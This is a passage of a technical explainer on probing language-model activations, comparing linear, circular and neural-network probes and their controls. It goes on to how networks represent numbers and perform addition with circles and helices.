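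Researchers classify the same findings differently. Lee and colleagues list circular representations of days and months as counterexamples to linear representation, whereas Geiger and colleagues call them multidimensional but linear. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also allows angles to carry meaning in a linear representation, as long as strength scales linearly.

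Circular features can be called linear because later layers can use them without computing an angle. Those layers start by taking dot products, which give them both coordinates. Moving three days forward means rotating the plane by 154°, which is a matrix multiplication. The model also adds the weekday vector to the vectors for everything else in the sentence, so the usual ways of analysing weights still apply.

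It can be argued that the distinction between linear and nonlinear encodings is a convention, because every encoding is linear in something. The toy onion's memory is exactly a weighted sum of token vectors, so the onion is linear too if that sum counts as what the network represents. Ease of reading doesn't settle the matter either, since two neurons can read "country" in the puzzle, and naming the day from its coordinates also takes a nonlinear step.

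Calling these encodings linear or nonlinear may be a convention, but they differ in how features can be changed and read. On an ideal circle, adding the same vector changes Monday to Thursday in every sentence, and the same two weighted sums are enough to read the day. In the puzzle, the vector that adds "country" depends on whether the text mentions food. In an onion, adding the same vector replaces the second token whatever the other tokens are, but reading the second token requires removing the first. In his note for Anthropic, Olah considered requiring that a linear function can approximately recover a feature's strength, which would exclude the onion. He wasn't sure how to state this condition precisely, or whether it belonged in the definition.

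### What a successful neural-network probe proves

A neural-network probe can succeed where a linear probe fails even if the encoding is linear. Under superposition, the neural network can do better by removing interference. It can also compute an answer that the model never computed. For example, if a model stores A and B along separate directions and never combines them, a probe with the single neuron described above will still compute their XOR perfectly.

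If no two inputs produce the same activation, the activation determines the input, and a large enough probe could in principle recover anything that can be computed from the text. Controls for memorisation help with this problem, and researchers have also proposed measuring a probe's complexity alongside its accuracy. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) note in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the debate over how to weigh complexity against accuracy was never settled.

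Failure is not decisive either. The neural-network probe that scored 4% on the onion missed information that the GRU used almost perfectly.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

Interventions seem to avoid this problem, since they test how the network's output changes. In causal abstraction, a common framework, a researcher proposes an algorithm with an intermediate variable and looks for an alignment map, an invertible function that transforms the activation so that certain coordinates hold that variable. The researcher then runs the network on two inputs, copies those coordinates from one transformed activation to the other, inverts the map, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

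Sutter and colleagues prove that this test becomes empty if the map can be any invertible function. Any algorithm for a task can then be aligned with any network, under five assumptions:

- The number of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
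- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption lets the map identify both inputs and compute what the algorithm would output after the swap. The third lets it choose an activation that makes the network produce that output, so the map itself performs the algorithm's computation.

In experiments, flexible maps succeeded even when the last assumption was false. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. Neural network maps perfectly aligned an algorithm for this task with Pythia models whose weights were still random. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only in a fully trained model.

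Linear maps may miss nonlinear encodings, but sufficiently flexible maps can fit an algorithm that the model doesn't implement. The authors feel their results favour a linear encoding here, because the linear map's accuracy rose with the model's, but they say they can't justify this formally.

Geiger and colleagues respond that an alignment may be real in a minimal sense without explaining much, and that a good explanation should predict behaviour on new inputs. One of Sutter and colleagues' own results supports this standard, because the flexible map failed on test sentences with names that had not appeared in training.

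Even linear maps can mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a linear map that appeared to find the carry in two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the carry from 27 + 64, for example, should change the answer from 91 to 81, and interventions of this kind usually worked. But the map had combined two directions that seemed unrelated in the model's own computation. One separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and the other shifted the answer by ten.

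Removing the plane containing both directions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes left it at 99.1% on average. The model hardly needed the plane to produce the answer, even though the plane controlled the answer so well. Other parts of the model may have compensated for its removal.

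## Which probes can tell the three explanations apart?

A flexible probe or alignment map can score well for reasons that have little to do with the model, so one good score is weak evidence for any of the three explanations. Comparing several probes trained on the same activations gives better evidence, because each explanation predicts a different pattern of high and low scores.

### Four probes on the same activations

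The comparison needs a single-direction probe with its output rounded, a circular probe, a multiclass linear probe and a small neural network. For $n$ values, the circular probe's output is

$$\hat{y} = \frac{n}{2\pi}\,\mathrm{atan2}(w_1\cdot x,\; w_2\cdot x),$$

where atan2 is the two-argument arctangent, here running from 0 to $2\pi$. All four probes should use the same layer, labels and training examples.

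For ordered values such as digits or months, the expected scores are:

| Explanation | One direction | Circular | Multiclass linear | Neural network | Easily confused with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle in a plane | Low | High | Same as circular | Same as circular | Separate directions, if noise is moderate |
| One direction plus interference | Depends on the noise | About the same | Slightly higher | Same or higher | Nonlinear encoding, if the neural network is far ahead |
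| Nonlinear encoding | Low | Low | Low | High | Interference |
| Separate direction for each value, plus noise | Low | Middling | High | High | Circle in a plane |
| Concept missing, or too little data | Low | Low | Low | Low | Very strong interference |

Of the three explanations, a circle and a line with interference are the easiest to tell apart. Suppose the best single direction for the day of the week has an R-squared of 0.66. If the days lie on a noise-free circle, rounding that direction's readings gets three of the seven days right (43%), while a circular or multiclass probe gets all seven. If the days lie along a line and interference causes the errors, rounding gets about 34% right, counting any reading below 0.5 as Monday and any above 5.5 as Sunday. The best multiclass probe gets only 38%. It does slightly better than rounding because it avoids the shrinkage of least squares,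 but the extra directions it can use contain no more information about the day.

A neural network probe that scores far above every linear probe is harder to interpret, because it may be decoding a nonlinear encoding, removing interference, or computing the answer itself. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) includes a check for the last possibility in its probes of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, for spatial relations. In the early layers, a neural network scored higher than a linear probe, reaching 0.214 at layer 2. But the same network scored 0.218 on a bag of words, which records only the words a text contains, and a linear probe on the bag of words reached 0.359. The neural network's advantage in CLIP is therefore poor evidence of a nonlinear encoding, since the words alone gave a score at least as high.

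### The digits in Gemma 2 2B

Sun and colleagues ran all four probes on Gemma's three-digit sums. The single-direction probe failed at every layer, and the other three levelled off at about 92%.

This pattern counts against interference as the main cause. The other features in the activations were the same for every probe. If the digit lay along one line and those features obscured it, adding a second weighted sum would have helped very little, but it closed the whole gap.

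The pattern is also evidence against a nonlinear encoding. The neural network, with 512 hidden units, could have decoded such an encoding, but it did no better than the probe that computes an angle from two weighted sums.

The multiclass probe's success is weaker evidence about the representation's shape than it seems. At the last layer, the model selects the next token by comparing weighted sums of the activation, after a rescaling that doesn't change their order. A nearly perfect multiclass linear probe for the digit the model is about to write must therefore exist there, whatever the representation's shape. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, guard against this by repeating their analysis of arithmetic after removing the answer token's output direction from the activations. The circular probe's success isn't guaranteed in this way, so its score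 is better evidence for a plane.

The range of sums weakens the case because it makes the circular probe's task easier. The smallest possible sum is 200, so the hundreds digit is always between 2 and 9, with 100 sums for each digit. Sun and colleagues trained the probe on the difference between its output and the digit, so an output of 9.9 for the digit 0 would have counted as an error of almost ten. This problem never arises because the data contain no 0 or 1, which leaves a gap on the circle between 9 and 2.

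Leaving out 0 and 1 also makes a single direction more useful. If 2 to 9 keep their places on a ten-digit circle, the best direction has an R-squared of 0.89, and rounding its predictions gives the correct digit for four of the eight. If the eight digits are spread evenly around the whole circle, the R-squared falls to 0.65. In a later test, Sun and colleagues applied probes trained on plain sums to Gemma's free-form solutions of word problems, and the single-direction probe was only 3% accurate at its best layer. Neither arrangement explains accuracy that low, so weak training or a shift in the activations must have added to the failure.

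The test set was also small. It had 240 sums, so a score of 92% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, and a modest advantage for the neural network could have gone unnoticed. The sample was not typical either, because the researchers deliberately included many of Gemma's errors, and Gemma gets only about 1% of such sums wrong.

The main result concerns one digit, in 800 sums with one prompt format. Sun and colleagues found similar patterns with subtraction, with numbers of up to five digits, and in Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft. In word problems, however, the circular probe fell behind:

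| Accuracy for the digit the model writes | One direction | Circular | Multiclass linear | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sums | Low | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Word problems with steps written as equations | Low | 85% | 92% | 92% |
| Free-form word problems, probes trained on sums | 3% | 66% | 87% | 85% |

A digit that lay entirely in one plane would not produce the gaps in the lower two rows. Suppose instead that the eight digits had eight unit vectors at right angles. A linear map could then place them around a circle, so a circular probe would work without noise even though the network did not arrange the digits in a circle. But the probe would need large weights, which magnify noise. The circular probe's room for error would equal one standard deviation when the noise in each coordinate reached about 0.15, compared with 0.08 for a single direction and 0.71 for a multiclass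 probe. On a true circle of radius 1, that noise level would be 0.31 for both the circular and multiclass probes.

The tie on plain sums therefore favours a plane, and the gaps in word problems suggest that some digit information lies outside it. The plane may also move slightly between kinds of text, which could make a two-direction probe less accurate.

### Reading numbers that were absent from training

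Number embeddings allow a harder test. The open model families Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 give each integer from 0 to 999 its own token and a single fixed embedding, so a researcher can test a probe on new examples only by leaving some numbers out of training. An ordinary multiclass probe can't identify those numbers because it has no trained weights for them.

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, solved this by calculating each number's weights from a fixed code. The score for number $i$ is

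$$(W_{\text{out}}\,s_i)\cdot(W_{\text{in}}\,x),$$

where $W_{\text{in}}$ reduces the embedding $x$ to 100 coordinates, $s_i$ is the code for $i$, and $W_{\text{out}}$ maps the code into the same 100 coordinates. In their sinusoidal probe, the code is a list of sines and cosines of $i$ at different frequencies. In their binary probe, it is $i$ written in base two. They also tested a linear probe and a logarithmic one, which predicts $\exp(a\cdot x+b)-1$.

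The researchers divided the numbers into 20 groups and tested each group with probes trained on the others. Across models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the sinusoidal probe did best in nearly every case and was often almost perfect. In Llama 3 1B, its only errors were on 0, 4, 977 and 999. Every probe scored zero on random vectors and on embeddings shuffled among the numbers, so the probes' accuracy depends on how the models arrange the embeddings.

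The linear probe's low accuracy is weak evidence against a size direction, because picking the exact number out of a thousand requires extreme precision. Even a linear probe with an R-squared of 0.999 would have a typical error of about 9, and rounding its output would give the right number only about 4% of the time. The binary probe is a fairer comparison because it has the same form as the sinusoidal probe. But its code has only ten entries, while the sinusoidal probe can use up to 100 dimensions, so some of the sinusoidal probe's advantage may come from its extra flexibility.

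OLMo 2 32B is an exception. The sinusoidal probe does poorly on its embeddings, which show little wave-like regularity, yet the model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. A probe that assumes embeddings have a particular shape can therefore fail on a model that is very good at arithmetic.

In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) extended the test from embeddings to every layer. Their improved probe ties each coordinate to a single wave, $a_j\sin(\phi_j+f_j\,i)$, and learns the wave's size, starting point and frequency. They tested it on six models, with numbers taken from recipes, dated documents, medical codes and mathematical questions, and again kept the test numbers out of training. The two sinusoidal probes were over 80% accurate in all but two cases and over 90% in most. The weak results were mostly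 in the first and last layers, where the numerical information is spread over many more coordinates. The study left out models above 30 billion parameters, so it doesn't resolve the puzzle of OLMo 2 32B.

They also trained probes on six days of the week and tested them on the seventh. The improved probe got six of the seven days right in every model, and 11 of the 12 months. The earlier sinusoidal probe got three to seven days and five to ten months right. If each day had an unrelated direction, the other six would give a probe little basis for placing the seventh, so this is good evidence of a shared order. These are each probe's best scores, though, so they are probably a little optimistic. The improved probe's one error was always the first item on the list. When the researchers reversed the order, the errors moved from Monday and January to Sunday and December, which points to a flaw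 in how the probe handles the value zero.

Their results also show that a probe trained on one prompt format may work poorly on another. In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on synthetic arithmetic prompts worked well on similar prompts but poorly on ordinary text. Probes trained on ordinary text worked on both.

### Learning the target as well as the direction

All these probes require the researcher to choose a target in advance, and the wrong target can make a probe fail for reasons unrelated to the feature's dimensionality. For example, if a model stores the logarithm of a number along one direction, a single-direction probe for the number itself will do poorly, even though a probe for its logarithm would be perfect.

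The Manifold Probe avoids this by learning the target. Modell has it search for a function $f$ of the concept's value $z$ that a weighted sum of the activation can predict as accurately as possible:

$$\min_{f,\,w,\,b}\; \mathbb{E}\big[(f(z) - w\cdot x - b)^2\big] \quad\text{with } \mathbb{E}[f(z)]=0,\; \mathbb{E}[f(z)^2]=1.$$

The second condition rules out $f=0$, which the probe could predict perfectly, and makes the remaining error equal to one minus the R-squared. The probe then finds the next most predictable function that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. With limited data, two penalties discourage large weights and very wiggly functions. A further regression finds the direction in which the activation moves as each function changes, and combining these directions gives an estimate of the whole curve or surface.

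On an ideal circle of weekdays, the Manifold Probe would find only the sine and cosine, each with an R-squared of 1. A fixed probe for the day's number would reach only 0.66. If the days lay along one line, the Manifold Probe would find only one function, however unevenly the days were spaced. Interference would lower that function's R-squared but wouldn't create a second one. Counting the functions that predict well on test data is therefore a fairly direct test of how many dimensions a concept uses.

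If a concept has only a few values, the method without penalties is equivalent to linear discriminant analysis, a standard way to find directions that separate groups. The best function then has an R-squared of $F/(1+F)$, where $F$ is the Fisher ratio.

Modell tested the probe on layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, using the names of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. The first function was close to the year itself, so its R-squared was about the same as an ordinary year probe's. But further functions were also predictable. When Modell rotated the first five to make them easier to interpret, they roughly separated the decades, with test R-squared values between 0.34 and 0.44. The other dimensions had gone unnoticed because single-direction probes had already found the year in this model.

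The second dataset contained 17,381 places in the United States. The most predictable function had a higher R-squared than either latitude or longitude, the targets that earlier researchers had chosen. Three functions were much more predictable than the rest. After a similar rotation of the first 32 functions, many of the 32 picked out individual states.

The extra functions may not all belong to the concept. The method assumes that everything else about an input is independent of the value being probed, but songs from the 1950s and the 1990s also differ in musical style. If the model represents style, the probe could count it as a function of the year. The method also needs a lot of data, perhaps tens of thousands of examples for the largest models. Modell suggests reducing the activations with PCA when fewer are available.

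To test whether the model uses the curve, Modell added the curve's point for a chosen year to the activation at the end of a work's title. This made the model more likely to give a release date within two years of the chosen one, especially at layers 8 and 14. The effect disappeared by layer 20. The experiment compared these changes only with unaltered runs. It didn't test moving the activation along a straight line, so it doesn't show that the bends in the curve matter.

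### Controls on the labels

Shuffling the labels exposes memorisation and leaks between the training and test data. A more demanding control uses labels that are as regular as the real ones but which the model is unlikely to represent. For example, linear probes on the number embeddings of Fu and colleagues' transformer predicted the last digit well, but were near chance for the remainder after division by 3, 7 or 9. The probe for division by 9 could use up to eight dimensions, so having many dimensions isn't enough to produce a good score.

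Passing the shuffled-label test doesn't show that a probe has found the intended concept. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) trained probes to separate 200 reasoning questions from 200 factual ones in Qwen3 0.6B, a very small open model. A single direction reached an AUC of 1.00, as did a probe that used all 1,024 coordinates, and random labels gave 0.48. But a classifier that used only the prompts' vocabulary reached 0.99. The tie between the two probes also doesn't show that the distinction has only one dimension, because a linear yes/no probe is always a single direction, however many coordinates it reads.

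Shuffling the order of the values is a better test of shape. The researcher keeps all the Mondays together and all the Tuesdays together, but numbers the days in a random order. A multiclass probe does exactly as well as before because the groups haven't changed. On a true circle, a circular probe should fail because a linear map of the plane can rotate, stretch or reflect the circle but can't rearrange the days around it. If each day had its own direction at right angles to the others, the circular probe would fit any order equally well. This control therefore separates two explanations that the four basic scores may not distinguish.

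### Counting dimensions

The centroids show how many dimensions separate a concept's values, but even random groups have slightly different averages, so eight digits will always appear to span seven dimensions. Kumar and colleagues set a threshold by shuffling the labels 1,000 times. They measured how far the centroids spread along successive perpendicular directions and kept only those whose spread exceeded 99% of the corresponding shuffled results.

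The first part of a test of four claims about arithmetic in three models counted the directions above a threshold. The other parts examined the shape, whether it belonged to the concept, and whether the model used it. Of 1,620 combinations of model, layer and concept, 89% had at least one direction above the threshold, and the typical number was nine. With enough data, even tiny differences pass such a threshold, so the share of the spread in each direction matters as well as the number of directions.

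Averages can also mislead when one group stands apart from the rest. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) counted how many principal components contained 90% of the spread among centroids in two Gemma models and one Qwen model. They needed four or five for a number's order of magnitude but only one for the depth of nested brackets. A single component suggests a simple line, yet probes for bracket depth were only 53% to 57% accurate on test data, despite scoring at least 99% on their training data. In one of the Gemma models, the centroids for depths 2 to 10 pointed in almost the same direction and only depth 0 stood apart. The single large component mostly distinguished "no nesting" from "some nesting" and gave little information about the depth.

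*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that another way to count dimensions, deleting a probe's direction and testing whether a new probe can still read the concept, overcounts them. In small models trained to track bracket depth or whether a count was odd or even, new probes recovered the original accuracy after the deletion. In one case, accuracy was 0.987 before and 0.988 after. Deleting every direction that a multiclass probe used made no difference either.

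The simplest explanation is duplication. Suppose a network stores a value $y$ twice, as $(y,y)$, and the first probe reads the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves $(0,y)$, and a new probe can still read $y$ from the second. Repeated deletion therefore counts two dimensions, even though $y$ is one-dimensional, as we can tell from its centroids, which all lie on one line.

### Does the error follow the value or its context?

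The average error for each value can also distinguish a circle from interference, but only after allowing for shrinkage. On a line with interference, shrinkage makes the average error $1-R^2$ times the value's distance from the mean, so the value accounts for a share $1-R^2$ of the squared error (34% when $R^2$ is 0.66). On a noise-free circle, the value accounts for all of the squared error.

A share far above $1-R^2$ therefore suggests that the arrangement of the values is the explanation. A curved but one-dimensional arrangement, such as a logarithmic scale, could also produce such a share. The order of the average readings helps distinguish this from a circle, because only a one-dimensional scale preserves the order of the values.

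### The procedure, with invented scores

Suppose a researcher has 6,000 sentences that mention a month, 500 for each month, and trains on half of them. They first reduce the activations to 100 principal components, so that there are far more examples than regression weights, and check that this doesn't lower the multiclass score. The scores below are invented, but those in steps 1, 2 and 7 are consistent with a circle of radius 1 and noise of 0.17 in each coordinate.

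1. Train the four probes on the same data. The single direction has an R-squared of 0.59 and is 24% accurate after rounding. The circular and multiclass probes both reach 87%, and the neural network 88%. The jump from 24% to 87% points to a plane, and the neural network's extra point is within the margin of error.
2. Compare the R-squared with the ceiling for a circle, which is 0.63 for twelve months. A score of 0.59 is what a slightly noisy circle would give. A score of 0.95 would have meant that the months had other useful dimensions.
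3. Shuffle the labels. All four probes fall to about 8%, which is chance for twelve months.
4. Shuffle the order of the months. The multiclass probe stays at 87% and the circular probe drops to 15%, so the months don't simply have twelve unrelated directions.
5. Leave out each month in turn. The circular probe is 84% accurate on months that were absent from its training data, so the other months largely determine where the missing one lies.
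6. Compare the centroids with those from shuffled labels. Only two directions exceed the chance level, and they contain 98% of the spread. Twelve random points would have little more than 18% of their spread in the best plane.
7. Split the single direction's squared error. The month accounts for 92% of it. If the months lay along a line with interference, the share would be 41%.
8. Test the same probes on a different kind of text. The circular and multiclass probes reach 83% and 84%, so the plane isn't peculiar to the original sentences.

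If the four scores in step 1 had been 24%, 25%, 27% and 28%, most of the evidence for the plane would have been gone, and interference or a missing concept would have been more likely. If they had been 24%, 25%, 27% and 88%, the next step would have been to train the same neural network on a bag of words. Because these sentences name the month, the bag of words would probably do just as well, so the researcher would need sentences that only imply the month.

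## How are numbers encoded, and why does addition need more than one direction?

A probe can find a circle in a model's activations without showing what the model uses it for. Addition is a good task for studying this because researchers know exactly what the network has to compute, and can check whether a computation using the geometry they see would give the right sum.

### Adding by rotating

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies small one-layer transformers trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The transformers were trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They memorised these pairs first and got new pairs right only thousands of training steps later.

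By then, the main network they studied had placed the numbers on several circles. On each circle, the number $a$ lies at the angle $\theta_a = 2\pi k a/113$, where the frequency $k$ is the number of turns the numbers make between 0 and 113. To add $a$ and $b$, the network needs the point at the angle $\theta_a+\theta_b$, whose coordinates are

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b,$$
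$$\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b + \cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b.$$

An ordinary clock face is a simpler example. Each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240°, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.87), and 7 is at 210°, with coordinates (−0.87, −0.5). The first formula gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The point (0, 1) is at 90°, which is 3 o'clock. This is the correct answer because 8 + 7 = 15, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 12.

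To choose an answer, the network takes the dot product of this point with the point for each candidate $c$. The result is $\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c)$, which is largest when $c$ is the right remainder.

Addition needs both coordinates of each number. The cosines of 4 and 8 are both −0.5, so a network that kept only the cosine could not distinguish 4 + 7, which is 11, from 8 + 7, which is 3.

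The formulas also multiply a coordinate of $a$ by a coordinate of $b$, which no weighted sum can do. Nanda and colleagues traced part of the multiplication to two of the four attention heads. In each of these heads, the amount of attention and the vector the head passed on varied at the same frequency, so their product contained the terms needed for the formulas.

The network the researchers analysed most closely used five frequencies, so its MLP needed ten directions to hold the answer, one for the cosine and one for the sine of each frequency. When they kept only the MLP's activity along those ten directions, the loss (the error that training reduces) halved. When they removed only that activity, the loss rose above that of random guessing. This is much stronger evidence than a probe gives, because it shows that the network relies on these directions.

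### Why a line cannot wrap around

For a fixed $b$, the two formulas rotate $a$'s point by $\theta_b$, and a rotation needs a plane. Suppose instead that the twelve hours lay along a line, and that adding one hour moved each position $x$ to $mx+c$. Adding twelve hours must return every position to where it started. Unless the positions never move, this requires $m=-1$, which returns them after only two steps. A single direction can therefore alternate between odd and even hours, but it cannot go through any longer cycle.

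This argument covers only scaling and shifting. A network could also add along a line and subtract 12 whenever the total reached 12, which takes an extra nonlinear step. Circles are the usual solution, but *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that some networks trained on the same kind of task arranged the numbers in lines or more complicated curves.

### Why one circle is not enough

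One circle determines the answer in principle, but only by a tiny margin. Because 113 is prime, every frequency spreads the numbers evenly around the circle, with neighbours 3.2° apart. The right answer scores 1 and its two neighbours score 0.998.

The right answer's neighbours differ between frequencies, however. At frequency 14, the closest numbers to the right answer are 8 above and 8 below it. At frequency 35, the same two numbers are almost opposite the right answer and score −0.99, so adding the scores from both frequencies rules them out. With all five of the network's frequencies weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer, 16 away, scores 2.6.

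The number of circles, one for each frequency, grows slowly with the modulus $n$. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proved that on the order of $\log n$ randomly chosen frequencies are enough to separate the right answer clearly from the other $n-1$. Their trained networks also used a number of frequencies that grew roughly as $\log n$. A network can therefore do modular addition in far fewer than $n$ dimensions, but with only one or two it would be hard to separate the right answer clearly.

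### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong and colleagues named this method the Clock algorithm and described an alternative. They studied a transformer with fixed attention weights, which could not use attention to multiply. It could pass only the average of the two numbers' points to its MLP.

The average turns out to contain the answer too:

$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\;\Big(\cos\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2},\ \sin\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}\Big),$$

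where $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the two points. The midpoint lies on a line through the centre at half the angle of the sum. On the clock face, 8 + 7 has its midpoint at 225°, and 1 + 2 has its midpoint at 45°, on the opposite side of the centre. Both sums leave 3, and doubling either angle gives 90°, the position of 3. All pairs with the same answer share such a line, and the thin wedges around these lines look like slices of pizza.

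An MLP can double an angle without multiplying its inputs together. Suppose a neuron computes the midpoint's component along the direction $\varphi$. If the component is negative, the neuron outputs zero. Otherwise, it adds a vector at angle $2\varphi$ to the answer, with length proportional to the component. If many such neurons cover all directions evenly, their vectors add up to one at twice the midpoint's angle.

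The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On the clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Extra frequencies also help with this problem, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The fixed-attention network got 33% of sums right when Zhong and colleagues kept only one of its circles, and 91% when they kept three.

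The factor $\cos\frac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}$ should make a Pizza network more confident when $a$ and $b$ are close together on the circle, while a Clock network should be equally confident at any distance. With one circle isolated, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's output scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

Zhong and colleagues also used two general measures to tell the algorithms apart. Gradient symmetricity is the similarity between the effects of small changes to $a$'s vector and to $b$'s. It was 99% in the fixed-attention network and 33% in an ordinary transformer. Distance irrelevance is roughly the share of the variation in the correct answer's score that remains among pairs with the same difference $a-b$. It was 0.17 in the fixed-attention network and 0.85 in the ordinary transformer.

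### Are they really different algorithms?

Later work suggests that the two networks differ less than these figures imply. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the inputs to groups of MLP neurons that shared a frequency in Zhong and colleagues' trained models. In both models, the pairs filled a disc, as they would if the network had simply added the two points. A Clock network should instead place them on the rim of a circle, at the angle of their sum. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the same pattern in hundreds of networks they trained themselves. They conclude that the Clock's angle sum could in theory be represented in the input to the MLP, but that this does not happen in practice.

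Their explanation starts from the form of a neuron's input, which is approximately

$$\cos(\theta_a+\phi_L)+\cos(\theta_b+\phi_R).$$

If the phases $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ are equal in every neuron, the group's inputs depend only on the two coordinates of the sum of the two points. If the phases vary independently, the inputs depend on four coordinates and keep the two circles separate, which gives a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut). Both transformers had nearly equal phases. Simple networks that received the two numbers' vectors side by side, with separate weights for each, had independent phases and formed a torus.

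In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) studied a transformer that looks up the values of variables and then adds them modulo 59. The vector entering its MLP was almost exactly the sum of one vector for each number. An isolated part of the network that received only this sum got 99.94% of the additions right.

Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) found evidence for Clock-like outputs in *Grokking Can Be Steered*. They trained networks without attention to add modulo 31, using many training methods. Every method that led to a general solution produced the same computation with angles, and none produced the Pizza version. This fits Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' analysis, because these networks had separate weights for the two numbers. With independent phases, the neurons' contributions add up to a vector whose length does not depend on $a-b$, so the output looks like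 a Clock even though no earlier step multiplied the coordinates.

The remaining disagreement is fairly narrow. Zhong and colleagues measured differences in the networks' outputs, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found similarities in the inputs to the MLP, so both findings can be correct. McCracken and colleagues treat Clock and Pizza as two versions of one more abstract algorithm. The choice between Clock and Pizza matters little for a probe, because each frequency takes up at least two dimensions in both.

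### The number helix

Training a small network only on modular addition strongly favors the use of circles. Language models learn from ordinary text, and ordinary addition does not wrap around, so it was unclear whether they would use circles too. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested this on three models with all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The 6-billion-parameter GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 6.9B got 77.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

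They began with GPT-J's activations for single numbers. The leading principal component rose almost in a straight line from 0 to 99, but jumped at 100, so three-digit numbers seem to have a somewhat different representation. The activations also repeated with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The researchers added a period of 100, partly because that component was large and partly because people write numbers in base ten. Their model of the activation for the number $a$ is

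$$h_a \approx C\,B(a), \qquad B(a) = \Big(a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\Big)\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

$B(a)$ lists nine functions of the number $a$, and the matrix $C$ gives each function a direction in the activation space. PCA first reduces the activations to 100 dimensions, and least squares then fits $C$. The sine with period 2 is zero for every whole number, so the helix occupies only eight dimensions.

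Nine functions could fit many shapes, so the researchers checked that the helix didn't fit merely because it was flexible. When they fitted it to the numbers in a random order, it had no useful effect on the model. They also fitted the period-100 part without any number ending in 3, then projected those numbers onto it. Each landed roughly where it should, with 93 between 89 and 95.

### Does the model use the helix?

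Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching to test whether the model uses the helix, since a good fit alone does not show this. They ran a model on a sum such as $a'+b$, replaced the activation at $a'$ with the helix's approximation of the activation for $a$, and measured how much the score for the answer $a+b$ rose. If the helix captures everything the model needs, this should raise the score as much as inserting the real activation for $a$.

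They compared the helix with three other ways of simplifying the activation. One kept the first nine principal components. Another used the circles without the line, and the last used a polynomial of degree nine. For GPT-J, the average rise in the right answer's score at the best layer was:

| Task | Real activation | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
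| $a-23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $a\times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of $a$ after division by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve $x-a=0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix achieves 86% of the effect of the real activation, and PCA achieves 73%. PCA keeps the directions in which the numbers differ most, so the helix's better result suggests that some smaller differences matter more for addition than some larger ones.

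The polynomial's low score is the most informative result on whether a single direction is enough. A polynomial of degree nine can follow a slow curve, such as the circle of period 100, quite closely. But it can turn at most eight times, while a wave of period 10 turns about twenty times between 0 and 99. The polynomial therefore keeps a number's approximate size but loses its last digit, and with only the approximate size, the effect falls to 37%. A straight line is a special case of the polynomial, so it would be unlikely to do much better.

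Removing the line from the helix lowers performance by only 0.38 points, even though the circles cannot fully replace it. By the formula for harmonics, the best direction through these four circles predicts the number with an R-squared of only about 0.62, so the circles-only version lacks much of the information about size. Since GPT-J still adds nearly as well with this version, it seems to rely mainly on the periodic components for addition.

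The helix does worse than PCA on three tasks. Two of them, multiplying by 1.5 and dividing by 5, are new kinds of arithmetic. The third, solving $x-a=0$, only requires the model to repeat $a$, but the helix still achieves only 68% of the effect. GPT-J's activations must contain information about numbers that the helix leaves out. The scores on the odd-or-even task are too small to support a conclusion.

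Removing the helix's dimensions while leaving the rest of the activation in place damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation. The patching results were broadly similar in Pythia and Llama.

### Building the sum

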